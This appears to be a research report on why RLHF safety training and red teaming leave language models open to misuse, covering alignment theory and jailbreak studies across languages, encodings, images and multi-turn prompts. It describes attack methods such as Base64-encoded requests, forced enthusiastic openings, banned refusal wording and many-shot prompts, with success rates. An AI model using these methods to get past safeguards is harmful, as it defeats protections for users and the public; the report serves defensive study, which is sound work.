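# Limits of RLHF and red teaming against AI misuse, and the case for safety training across input forms

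## How models are trained and tested against misuse

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Misuse means deliberately using such a model to cause harm, for instance to write malware or commit fraud, as distinct from the model acting badly by itself. To prevent misuse, developers filter the training data, train the model to decline harmful requests, and attack it themselves to find its failures. Many also add a safety classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Developers build and test all these measures on particular inputs, but an attacker can choose others.

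This section uses two models as examples. InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022, established the usual training method. Beam, which Reflection AI released in November 2026, is a current open-weight model, meaning its parameters (the "weights") are public and anyone can retrain it.

### From pretraining to release

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Reflection AI pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Pretraining gives the model knowledge and skills, including any dangerous knowledge in the text, but does not teach it to refuse requests.

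Data filtering removes material from the training text so that the model never learns it. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's corpus, but left detection tailored to specific harms for future models. Keeping Beam from helping with a weapon therefore depends mostly on the later stages.

Those later stages make up safety training: any training after pretraining meant to make a model decline harmful requests. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example requests paired with the desired answers. For InstructGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe, the examples covered about 13,000 prompts, and a team of some 40 contractors wrote the model answers. For Beam, Reflection AI had a model write most of the reasoning that accompanies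 a safe answer. The procedure ran as follows:

1. A model received the company's safety policy together with a request, and produced several candidate answers with their reasoning.
2. An AI judge discarded candidates that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones.
3. A second model rewrote the surviving reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy.
4. Reflection AI deleted the policy from the training example, so that Beam had to learn the behavior without the rules in view.

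The requests included plainly harmful ones, harmless ones that look harmful, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. After each round, the team searched for prompts that still produced bad answers and added them to the data. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the dataset for this stage.

Writing ideal answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better, so the next stage uses comparisons. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the company trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is only an estimate of people's opinion but should be higher for answers they prefer. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and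 those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well on that reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

**maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )**

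Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer that the model generates, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E denotes the average over prompts and answers. π represents the probabilities that the model under training gives to possible answers, and π_ref represents those of the reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without that penalty, the model could drift toward strange answers that the reward model no longer scores accurately.

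The formula averages over training prompts, so a harmful request unlike any of them contributes nothing to it. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, which makes low-scoring answers rarer but not impossible. If a model had only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and their rewards differed by five times β, the worse answer would still appear about once in 150 tries.

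The formula by itself doesn't favor refusal either. Whether a model learns to refuse depends on what the labelers reward, and during InstructGPT's training OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request might be harmful. Harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluation. Beam's reinforcement learning was aimed at safety much more directly, and it used an AI judge instead of a reward model learned from human rankings. The judge passed an answer if it refused or redirected a harmful request, or if it answered a harmless one. The training mixture held five harmful tasks for every harmless one. For jailbreaks, the judge also received the plain request behind the disguise, which made its verdicts more accurate on encoded requests, evidently because a disguise can mislead the judge as well as the model.

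During reinforcement learning, the model's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the SFT model, but its compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Both changes partly reversed when Reflection AI merged this safety-trained model with one trained for capability.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. In safety work, the preferred answer is typically a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, describes sampling several answers to each harmful prompt and forming a pair when they include both.

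Developers red-team a model before release, and often throughout training. Reflection AI bought 1,500 hours of red teaming from two outside firms, fed earlier failures back into training, and then published Beam's weights.

### What red teaming means

In this report, red teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its failures. Others use the term much more loosely. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which doesn't specify who tests, for how long, for which harms, or what happens afterwards. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 and surveyed 104 research papers. It found no agreed definition and no standard for reporting results. Some companies ran a single round and others ran many. Crowdworkers spent 30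 to 50 minutes on a task, while two exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Each of the six exposed harmful behavior, including behavior that more systematic tests had missed, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

Practitioners also disagree about the purpose of red teaming, so a company's statement that it red-teamed its model conveys very little by itself. Among the red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), contractors at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, whereas a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) takes the main goal to be covering everything harmful a system might do, but acknowledges that the field has no coherent theory. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects to treating red teaming as a search for clever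 ways to break a model, and would extend it to the developer's own processes and incentives. Red teaming is older in cybersecurity, but according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), AI and cybersecurity red teamers work mostly apart.

### Counting failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful attempts that draw a harmful answer. A second measure, the over-refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that declines to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. If a model gives harmful answers to 2 of 20 harmful requests and declines 3 of 20 harmless ones, its ASR is 10% and its over-refusal rate is 15%. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of 0% but be useless, so neither rate is very informative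 without the other.

On Reflection AI's own test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The harmless requests in that test were close to dangerous subjects. Beam refused only 2.3% of 100,000 ordinary prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

An ASR also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the example of a harmful request that succeeds 1% of the time. Over 392 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They chose 392 because Huang and colleagues had earlier compared two attacks on a model from 2023, sampling 392 answers per request for one and a single answer for the other, and reported success rates of 89% and 31% respectively. Because the attacks got such different numbers of tries, the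 gap is weak evidence of which one is better.

Judges also introduce error. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each actually fail half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, the measured attack success rates can be 60% and 46%.

Outside testing of Beam shows that the success rate of single attempts can differ widely from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Reflection AI reports that single attempts rarely succeeded in cyber offense, influence operations and general harmful content, but a persistent search could find a working path in most scenarios. For biological and chemical weapons, it found a working path in fewer than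 half of the scenarios. The share of scenarios is the more informative measure of what a determined person could obtain.

### Two attackers, two kinds of claim

An attacker who can only send inputs, through a chat window or a programming interface, has to find words, images or sounds that get past the safeguards. The developer can monitor traffic, block accounts and add safety classifiers. An attacker who has the model's weights can run it on private hardware without these controls, and can also alter it. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, note that access to the weights lets an attacker calculate effective inputs instead of guessing, and that some of these inputs also work on closed models.

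Retraining is the more basic problem. It can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, severely reduced safety in Qwen2.5 but caused no obvious loss in Llama 3. Someone trying to remove refusals has a wider choice of data. Beam's refusal rates and Gray Swan's results come from sending inputs to the model as released, so they are not evidence of how a retrained copy would behave.

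An average-case safety claim holds that failures are few on typical inputs, while a stronger, worst-case guarantee holds that no input causes a failure. Every rate quoted so far supports, at most, an average-case claim. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A failure rate of one per million requests would escape most tests, yet it would produce about a thousand harmful answers in a billion requests.

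Better statistics narrow this gap but do not close it. Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents an efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs. Both methods produce estimates for an assumed population of inputs, but attackers do not choose inputs from that population at random.

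In one of Reflection AI's tests, hidden instructions in the material Beam was reading did not divert Beam in any of the 560 episodes run with a defensive instruction in place. The company cautions that 0.00% is "not a zero failure rate" against other attacks. Even for the one fixed attack tested, 560 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about half a percent, if the episodes are treated as independent random draws.

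### Input form and internal representation

The inputs a test leaves out often differ from the tested ones only in form. An input form is the way a request is expressed, such as its language, script, encoding or medium. The table shows one harmless question in several forms.

| Input form | The same question |
|---|---|
| English | What time is it? |
| Spanish | ¿Qué hora es? |
| Base64, a standard encoding of data as plain characters | V2hhdCB0aW1lIGlzIGl0Pw== |
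| Letter-substitution cipher | Jung gvzr vf vg? |
| Program code | print("What time is it?") |
| Image | A photograph of the written question |
| Audio | A recording of someone asking it |
| Several turns | "What time" in one message, "is it?" in the next |

The internal representation is the pattern of activity inside the network that stands for the input. A text model splits its input into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and transforms those numbers through many layers. The English and Base64 versions share almost no tokens, so they start out as very different numbers. If the network has learned that they mean the same thing, their patterns may become similar in later layers, but they may also remain different. Anyone can inspect the input form, which the sender chooses, but researchers have to measure the internal representation.

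A refusal learned from English examples should also work in Spanish if it depends on a pattern that requests in both languages share. If it depends on features of English text, it may fail on a Spanish request that the model is able to follow. InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was more than 96% English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, an early sign that abilities, at least, can extend across languages. Researchers use the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where abilities extend to inputs that safety training does not reach.

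## Theory: what can be proved about harmful behaviour that remains after training

RLHF makes harmful answers less likely, and its objective is simple enough that we can calculate by how much. There are also theorems about attackers who search for a prompt that undoes the training. Both the calculation and these theorems rest on assumptions that real models only partly meet.

### The optimum of the RLHF objective

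For a single prompt x, the objective is a sum over the possible answers y:

**J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]**

The optimum that Rafailov and colleagues give is:

**π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)**

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that no other model does better, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x). Substituting that into the objective leaves:

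**J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_opt )**

The first term is the same for every model. The KL term is zero if π equals π_opt and positive otherwise, so π_opt is the only optimum.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a harmful one with reference probability 0.3 and a refusal with 0.7, and β is 1. If the reward model scores the refusal 5 points higher, the odds of the harmful answer fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its probability falls to 0.29%. An attacker who can draw 1,000 independent answers will still get at least one harmful answer about 94% of the time. If the same request arrives in an input form that the reward model cannot read, both answers get the same score and the probability of the harmful one stays at 0.3.

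| Reward gap | β | Probability of the harmful answer | Chance of at least one in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 30% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 2.1% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.29% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.002% | 2% |

A weaker penalty (a smaller β) makes training more effective only where the reward model scores harmful and harmless responses differently. Reflection AI addresses the failure to distinguish them by giving its judge the plain request behind a disguise, but only for disguises that the company included in training.

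Smaller scoring errors matter too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the damage from an imperfect reward model depends on the exponential of its error divided by β. If the reward model in the example overrates the harmful answer by 2 points, the gap shrinks from 5 to 3 and the harmful answer becomes about seven times as likely. Averaging several reward models cancels their independent errors but not the errors they share. Reward models that were all trained on English comparisons could well make the same errors on other input forms.

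The formula describes a perfectly optimized model and treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to refuse one prompt may lead it to refuse others that weren't in training. The formula can't predict whether this will happen. It also treats an answer as a single choice, whereas a network produces one token at a time, and safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens.

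*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls this kind of training "support-preserving", meaning that the model can still output anything it could output before, so the probability of a harmful output never reaches zero. This is not alarming in itself, because language models normally give every string of tokens some positive probability, including correct instructions for things they know nothing about. The risk depends on how large the probability is and whether an attacker can raise it.

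### Behavior Expectation Bounds

A system that always returned its most likely answer would never give the harmful one in the example, however often the attacker repeated the request, so the attacker would have to change the prompt. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions there is always a prompt that works. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and bounds the average score of the model's next sentence.

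The main assumption is that the model's distribution over text, P, is a mixture of two components:

**P = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good**

It is as if the model were continuing a text by either a malicious writer or a well-behaved one, without knowing which. The weight α is the probability of the malicious writer before the model has read anything, and safety training makes it small. Reading a prompt s then changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

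**odds of P_bad after s = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(s) / P_good(s)**

A prompt that the malicious writer would be much likelier to produce therefore pushes the model toward that writer's behavior.

The theorem also requires the bad component to behave badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. The two components must also be distinguishable, meaning that however long the text already is, each new sentence drawn from the bad component must supply, on average, more than a fixed amount d of evidence that the bad component wrote it. Wolf and colleagues call this amount β, which here already stands for the KL penalty. It is measured in nats, and each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

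Under these conditions, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is:

**( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ) / d**

This follows because sentences drawn from the bad component supply more than d nats each on average, so at least one sequence of n sentences supplies more than n × d. The odds therefore grow exponentially with prompt length while α stays fixed, so a long enough prompt will overcome any α above zero.

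Suppose α is 0.0001 and each sentence adds one nat. The odds start at about 1 to 10,000, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2. After nine sentences the bad component's weight is 45%, and after ten it is 69%. If training made α a hundred times smaller, the attacker would need only about five more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to some common safeguards, which lengthen the attack but don't prevent it. A system prompt that tells the model to behave well lengthens the attack by an amount roughly proportional to the prompt's length. In a conversation, each refusal counts as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh it. If the developer samples n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs another log(n)/d sentences, which is about seven for 1,000 answers when d is 1.

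### Whether real models are mixtures

The theorem requires the worse part of the distribution to stay bad after every prompt. Being able to split any distribution into a better part and a worse part doesn't guarantee this, because a text source that is malicious in general might still contain refusals of particular requests. The distinguishability condition is easier to relax. Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence per sentence can shrink as the prompt grows, as long as the total still increases without limit. But a real model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so if α is small enough, the required prompt could be too long.

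Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from 2023. Since nobody can extract a real model's components, they fine-tuned a copy on statements expressing an unwanted attitude and used the copy as a stand-in for the bad component. From their measurements, they estimated that about three sentences from the copy should be enough to make the original model express the attitude, and the observed number was similar. A system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

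However, the chat model resisted when the sentences were joined in one format and gave in when they were joined in another. A mixture model can account for this only by assigning the two formats different components or weights, which makes it less useful for predicting which inputs will cause failures. The test also measured attitudes, such as agreeableness, in only the next sentence. Useful help with a weapon would require a long, accurate answer, which a component with a malicious tone might be unable to give.

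The estimate of d was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture from this that RLHF may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out, so that each hostile sentence has more effect.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the mixture idea more directly. They derived a formula for how a Bayesian mixture should respond as a prompt supplies more examples of a behavior, then trained small models on text from five artificial sources and fine-tuned them on one of them. According to the fitted formula, light fine-tuning sharply raised the prior weight of that source but left the models' knowledge of the others largely intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the other sources stopped coming back. In Llama 3.1 8B, safety training had lowered the prior probability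 of harmful behavior but had not made it harder for examples in the prompt to bring that behavior back.

This supports the idea that safety training mostly lowers α, but it doesn't establish that models are mixtures. Three other curves, which have no Bayesian interpretation, fitted the fine-tuned small models about as well, and all of them fitted worse after extensive DPO.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) notes that attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of compliance have worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, as one would expect if longer prompts carry more evidence. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applies the mixture account to models that also take images. It relaxes one condition by allowing both components to give harmful answers, as long as the bad one is more likely to do so.

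The same attacks have other explanations. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the harmful examples as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, which moves the model's internal representation of a request away from the region associated with refusal. Adding one safe example at the end of the prompt counteracts this shift. In a mixture, that one example would have to carry about as much evidence as the many harmful ones it offsets. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) studies small changes to a harmful input that make a model answer instead of refusing, even though the model still represents the request as harmful. Its explanation does not use the mixture's two writers. Successful jailbreaks are therefore only weak evidence for the mixture account in particular.

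### A statistical argument about rewording

An attacker can also keep the request and change how it is phrased. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) divides a prompt into a concept, which is what the prompt is about, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change the query but not the concept, much as changing the input form of a request keeps its content the same.

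Su and colleagues assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query affects only their probabilities. They also assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, and that by rewording the request an attacker can shift the model's output probabilities toward harm by a distance ε. A jailbreak occurs once the harmful answers together have a probability of at least p. Training could produce many different models, and the chance that it produces one the attacker can jailbreak is at least:

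**1 − γ_s · ( 1 − Φ( a + ε · √(n − 1) ) )**

Here n is the number of possible answers, h is the number of harmful answers, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number a grows with h and is approximately (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p)). The factor γ_s measures how strongly training concentrates on outputs the attacker cannot reach, compared with picking the output probabilities uniformly at random.

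With 1,001 possible answers, 101 of them harmful, and both p and ε set to 0.1, a is 0 and Φ is about 0.9992. If γ_s is 1, meaning no concentration, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 99.9%. If γ_s is 1,000, the guaranteed probability drops to 22%, and above roughly 1,280 the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

The paper's conclusion that jailbreaking is unavoidable depends heavily on γ_s. Safety training aims to concentrate a model on safe outputs, and if it always succeeded, the bound would be zero or less. Su and colleagues consider that unrealistic because pretraining text contains far more harmful answers than the number of safe answers developers can write. But the number of answers does not determine their probabilities, and a model can give nearly all the probability to a single standard refusal.

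The assumption about ε is also strong, since how far rewording can move a real model is much of what we want to find out. The assumption about concepts fails if the model cannot read the new wording and may produce nonsense instead. The argument therefore applies better to capable models than to weak ones.

Su and colleagues also point out that the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model's answers to a harmful prompt, including the harmful ones. Their modified objective, E-RLHF, instead compares the trained model with the reference model's response to a safer version of the prompt, for example one that begins with a reminder about ethical standards. In the formula for the optimal model, π_ref(y | x_safe) replaces π_ref(y | x). Suppose the safer prompt lowers the reference probability of the harmful answer from 0.3 to 0.03. With a reward gap of 5, the trained model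 then gives the harmful answer 0.02% of the time instead of 0.29%, and the chance of getting it at least once in 1,000 tries falls from 94% to 19%.

In 2024 experiments, they applied this change to DPO and tested the resulting model against 11 kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The model scored 6.6 for general helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for ordinary DPO. The gain depended on how the reminder was worded. The weakest of four versions made almost no difference on the first set and was slightly worse than ordinary DPO on the second. Adding the reminder to harmless prompts as well made the models less safe. The method therefore relies on recognizing which training prompts are harmful, which is hardest when they are disguised.

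### How much reward a KL budget can buy

E-RLHF changes what the penalty compares the model with. Monteiro Paes and colleagues keep the usual comparison and ask how much reward any method could gain for a given KL divergence from the reference model. They prove that the gain at the optimum is exactly:

**β · [ KL( π_opt ‖ π_ref ) + KL( π_ref ‖ π_opt ) ]**

In the two-answer example, if the refusal scores 5 and the harmful answer scores 0, the average reward rises from 3.5 to 4.99. The two divergences are 0.34 and 1.15 nats, which add up to the gain of 1.49, but only the first counts toward the KL budget. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the limit before training from the reference model's own answers, typically using fewer than a thousand per prompt.

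They compared four methods with this limit. Best-of-N generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), change the model itself. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every budget, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. But at the largest budgets, best-of-N needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt, which takes too much computation for ordinary use.

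In the two-answer example, best-of-N returns the harmful answer only if all N sampled answers are harmful. With five samples, the probability of this is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, slightly lower than the 0.29% from RLHF. This works only if the reward model can tell the answers apart. If it cannot read them, best-of-N in effect picks at random, and the probability is 30% again.

The shortfall of the trained methods suggests that some of the harm left after training comes from imperfect algorithms, which developers can improve. Both test models were small, so the size of the shortfall in today's leading models is unclear. The limit also concerns average reward, so a model could reach it and still fail badly on a few prompts, or on any kind of harm that the reward model does not detect.

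A harmful answer can also be removed completely within a limited KL budget. If the harmful answer has probability 0.3 and the refusal has 0.7, moving all the probability to the refusal gives a KL divergence of −log(0.7), or 0.36 nats, barely more than the 0.34 at the RLHF optimum. The optimum keeps a trace of the harmful answer because removing the last trace would gain almost no reward, while the penalty rises more and more steeply. If training used a fixed budget of at least 0.36 nats instead of a penalty, the best solution in this example would be to delete the harmful answer entirely.

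### Cost, removal and outside safeguards

A proof that a failing input exists doesn't show how hard that input is to find. Wolf and colleagues construct theirs by sampling from the model's bad component, and they show that most sufficiently long samples will work. But an attacker has no access to that component. The fine-tuned copy was a workable substitute, but the researchers could make it only because Llama 2's weights are public. An attacker who can only send prompts has to search in other ways, and only red-team exercises can measure how much effort that takes.

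The theorems also assume that some harmful behavior remains after training. If α is zero, Wolf and colleagues' result no longer applies, and Su and colleagues explicitly assume that training has not eliminated the harmful answers. Developers can try to make this assumption false by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The theorems don't rule out success, but they provide no way to verify it. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of language-model theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues, lists the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees among the field's open challenges.

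Safeguards outside the model can reduce the risk further. In the running example, the attacker gets a harmful answer from 0.29% of tries. If a safety classifier missed 1% of those answers at random, the attacker's chance of getting at least one in 1,000 tries would fall from 94% to about 3%. Without a classifier, blocking the account after ten tries would also limit the chance to about 3%.

Dutt and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Ball and colleagues, who used cryptography to construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, although a more powerful model can recover the hidden request. This is a worst-case result for filters with much less computing power than the model they protect. It doesn't show that ordinary attackers can produce such prompts, or that a filter as capable as the model would miss them.

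Dutt and colleagues also ran several models behind simple filters and gave the filters increasing numbers of queries. The measured rate of harmful output fell at first, then leveled off above zero. But they identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining output counted as harmful may have been harmless text that contained those keywords. This plateau is therefore poor evidence of a fundamental lower limit.

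The 3% figure for the classifier also depends on its mistakes being unrelated to the model's. If a classifier checks only inputs and was trained on the same kinds of examples as the model, a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other. A classifier that checks outputs has an advantage if the model answers a disguised request in plain language, but not if the attacker can get the model to disguise its answer too.

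## Controlled comparisons: the same request in different forms

The theorems show that a model can still give harmful answers after training, but they don't identify which changes to an input produce those answers. To find out, researchers can send a model the same request in two forms and compare its answers. If both forms mean the same thing and the model consistently refuses one but answers the other, the difference in form must be the cause.

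### Two explanations for jailbreaks

By early 2023, people were sharing many jailbreaks online, but there was little systematic explanation of why they worked. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt can set a model's safety training against its training to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly. The second is mismatched generalization, which occurs, for example, when a model learns to read Base64 during pretraining but never sees a Base64 request during safety training.

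*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested both ideas on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own red teaming. For competing objectives, it compared attacks with near-copies that lacked the part supposed to cause the conflict. One attack told the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests under this attack, compared with 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Another attack banned the usual wording of refusals. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests under that ban, and to none when the rules encouraged the wording instead. The samples are small (22% is seven requests), but both attacks were less effective without the conflicting part, as the explanation predicts.

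The clearest evidence for mismatched generalization comes from Base64. GPT-4 answered 3% of the harmful requests in plain English, 9% when only the request was in Base64, and 34% when both the request and the answer were. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests, but 91% of its responses were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. The more capable model was therefore more vulnerable. This evidence is indirect, since only the companies knew which inputs their safety training had included.

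Wei and colleagues conclude that building larger models won't solve the problem, because every new ability, such as decoding another cipher, adds inputs that safety training has to cover. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64, for example, can't flag a harmful request written in it. Training against particular kinds of attack didn't seem to be enough either. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless request in the same format. But at least one of 28 attacks succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

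However, GPT-4 refused 66% of the Base64 requests, so being able to read an input form may also help a model recognize harmful requests.

### Safety across linked inputs

Many of the 2023 attacks added instructions to the request, so they changed more than its form. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, focus on inputs with the same meaning. They define a linking, M, that pairs every input in one set with exactly one input in another, such as English requests with their Welsh translations. Paired inputs must mean the same thing and be equally harmful. A system is "M-link safe" if a safe response to any input guarantees a safe response to its partner.

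This definition concerns consistency rather than overall safety. A model that answered every harmful request in both forms would satisfy it, because it would never give the safe response that triggers the condition. A model that refused everything would also satisfy it. M-link safety is therefore valuable only if the model also has a low ASR in one of the forms and a low over-refusal rate.

Broomfield and colleagues built two sets of linked harmful requests. The first has 4,136 instructions, disguised by word substitution, that ask for an answer in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil. Each comes both as a single message and split over several turns, for a total of 24,816 examples. The second set has 500 instructions in 13 versions each, or 6,500 examples. Some versions are plain text, and others put the sensitive phrase into one image or spread it over several. Some also use colors as a code for substituting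 words.

The tests covered GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the ASR for the English requests in the second set.

| Model | Text | One image | Several images | Several images with a color code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% | 50% |
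| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% | 24% |

Some models with low rates in text had much higher rates with images. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 3% in text to 72% with a single image, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 1% to 25% with several images. But a single image made no difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o mini was safer with ordinary images than with text.

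The scoring makes some of these gaps look larger than they are. An automated judge rated each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful if any of three runs scored above zero. Gemini 1.5 Flash's 72% success rate corresponds to an average score of 0.39, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 25% to 0.09.

The image requests also included instructions to work out the hidden phrase and give detailed steps without naming it. Competing objectives may therefore explain part of the difference between text and images. The comparison between one image and several is cleaner because mainly the layout changes.

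Splitting a request over several turns made little difference on average, with an ASR of 24.1% compared with 21.0% for single messages. Some individual results differed more, in both directions. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single message. When the request asked GPT-4 to answer in Welsh, the ASR was 58% in a single message and 4% over several turns. The comparison isn't perfect, because in the multi-turn version the model's own replies become part of the conversation.

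### When a low success rate means incomprehension

Image requests in Welsh and Tamil succeeded 8.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% in English. The models understood only 2.8% of the Welsh and Tamil image requests, compared with 44.8% of the same requests as text. The judge gave a score of zero both to refusals and to answers that missed the point, so the lower attack success rate alone isn't evidence of better safety.

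Misreading can also raise the attack success rate (ASR). GPT-4o had an ASR of 86% for Welsh requests in a single image, although a separate check found that it understood only 3.6% of them. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the judge counted many answers to misread requests as harmful.

Among single-message requests that the models understood, the ASR was 38.6% when the request asked for the answer in a cipher and 22.9% when it did not. Across all single-message requests, asking for a cipher appeared to make no difference, with an ASR of 20.2% compared with 21.7% without one. A model that got better at ciphers could therefore become easier to misuse even if its safety training stayed the same, as Wei and colleagues had predicted.

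A model can also achieve a low attack success rate (ASR) by refusing unusual forms altogether. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests that used split-up or color-coded images, and its ASR on the harmful versions was 13%. GPT-4o refused 13% of the harmless requests and had an ASR of 44%. Claude's lower ASR is therefore weak evidence that it recognized the harmful content.

### Restating the request in plain English

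If a model's refusals work best in plain English, a developer can translate unusual inputs into plain English before the model judges them. Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that does this:

1. A model restates the input, including any images, as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The protected model responds to the restated version.
3. If that response is a refusal, the user receives the refusal.
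4. Otherwise, the protected model responds to the original input.

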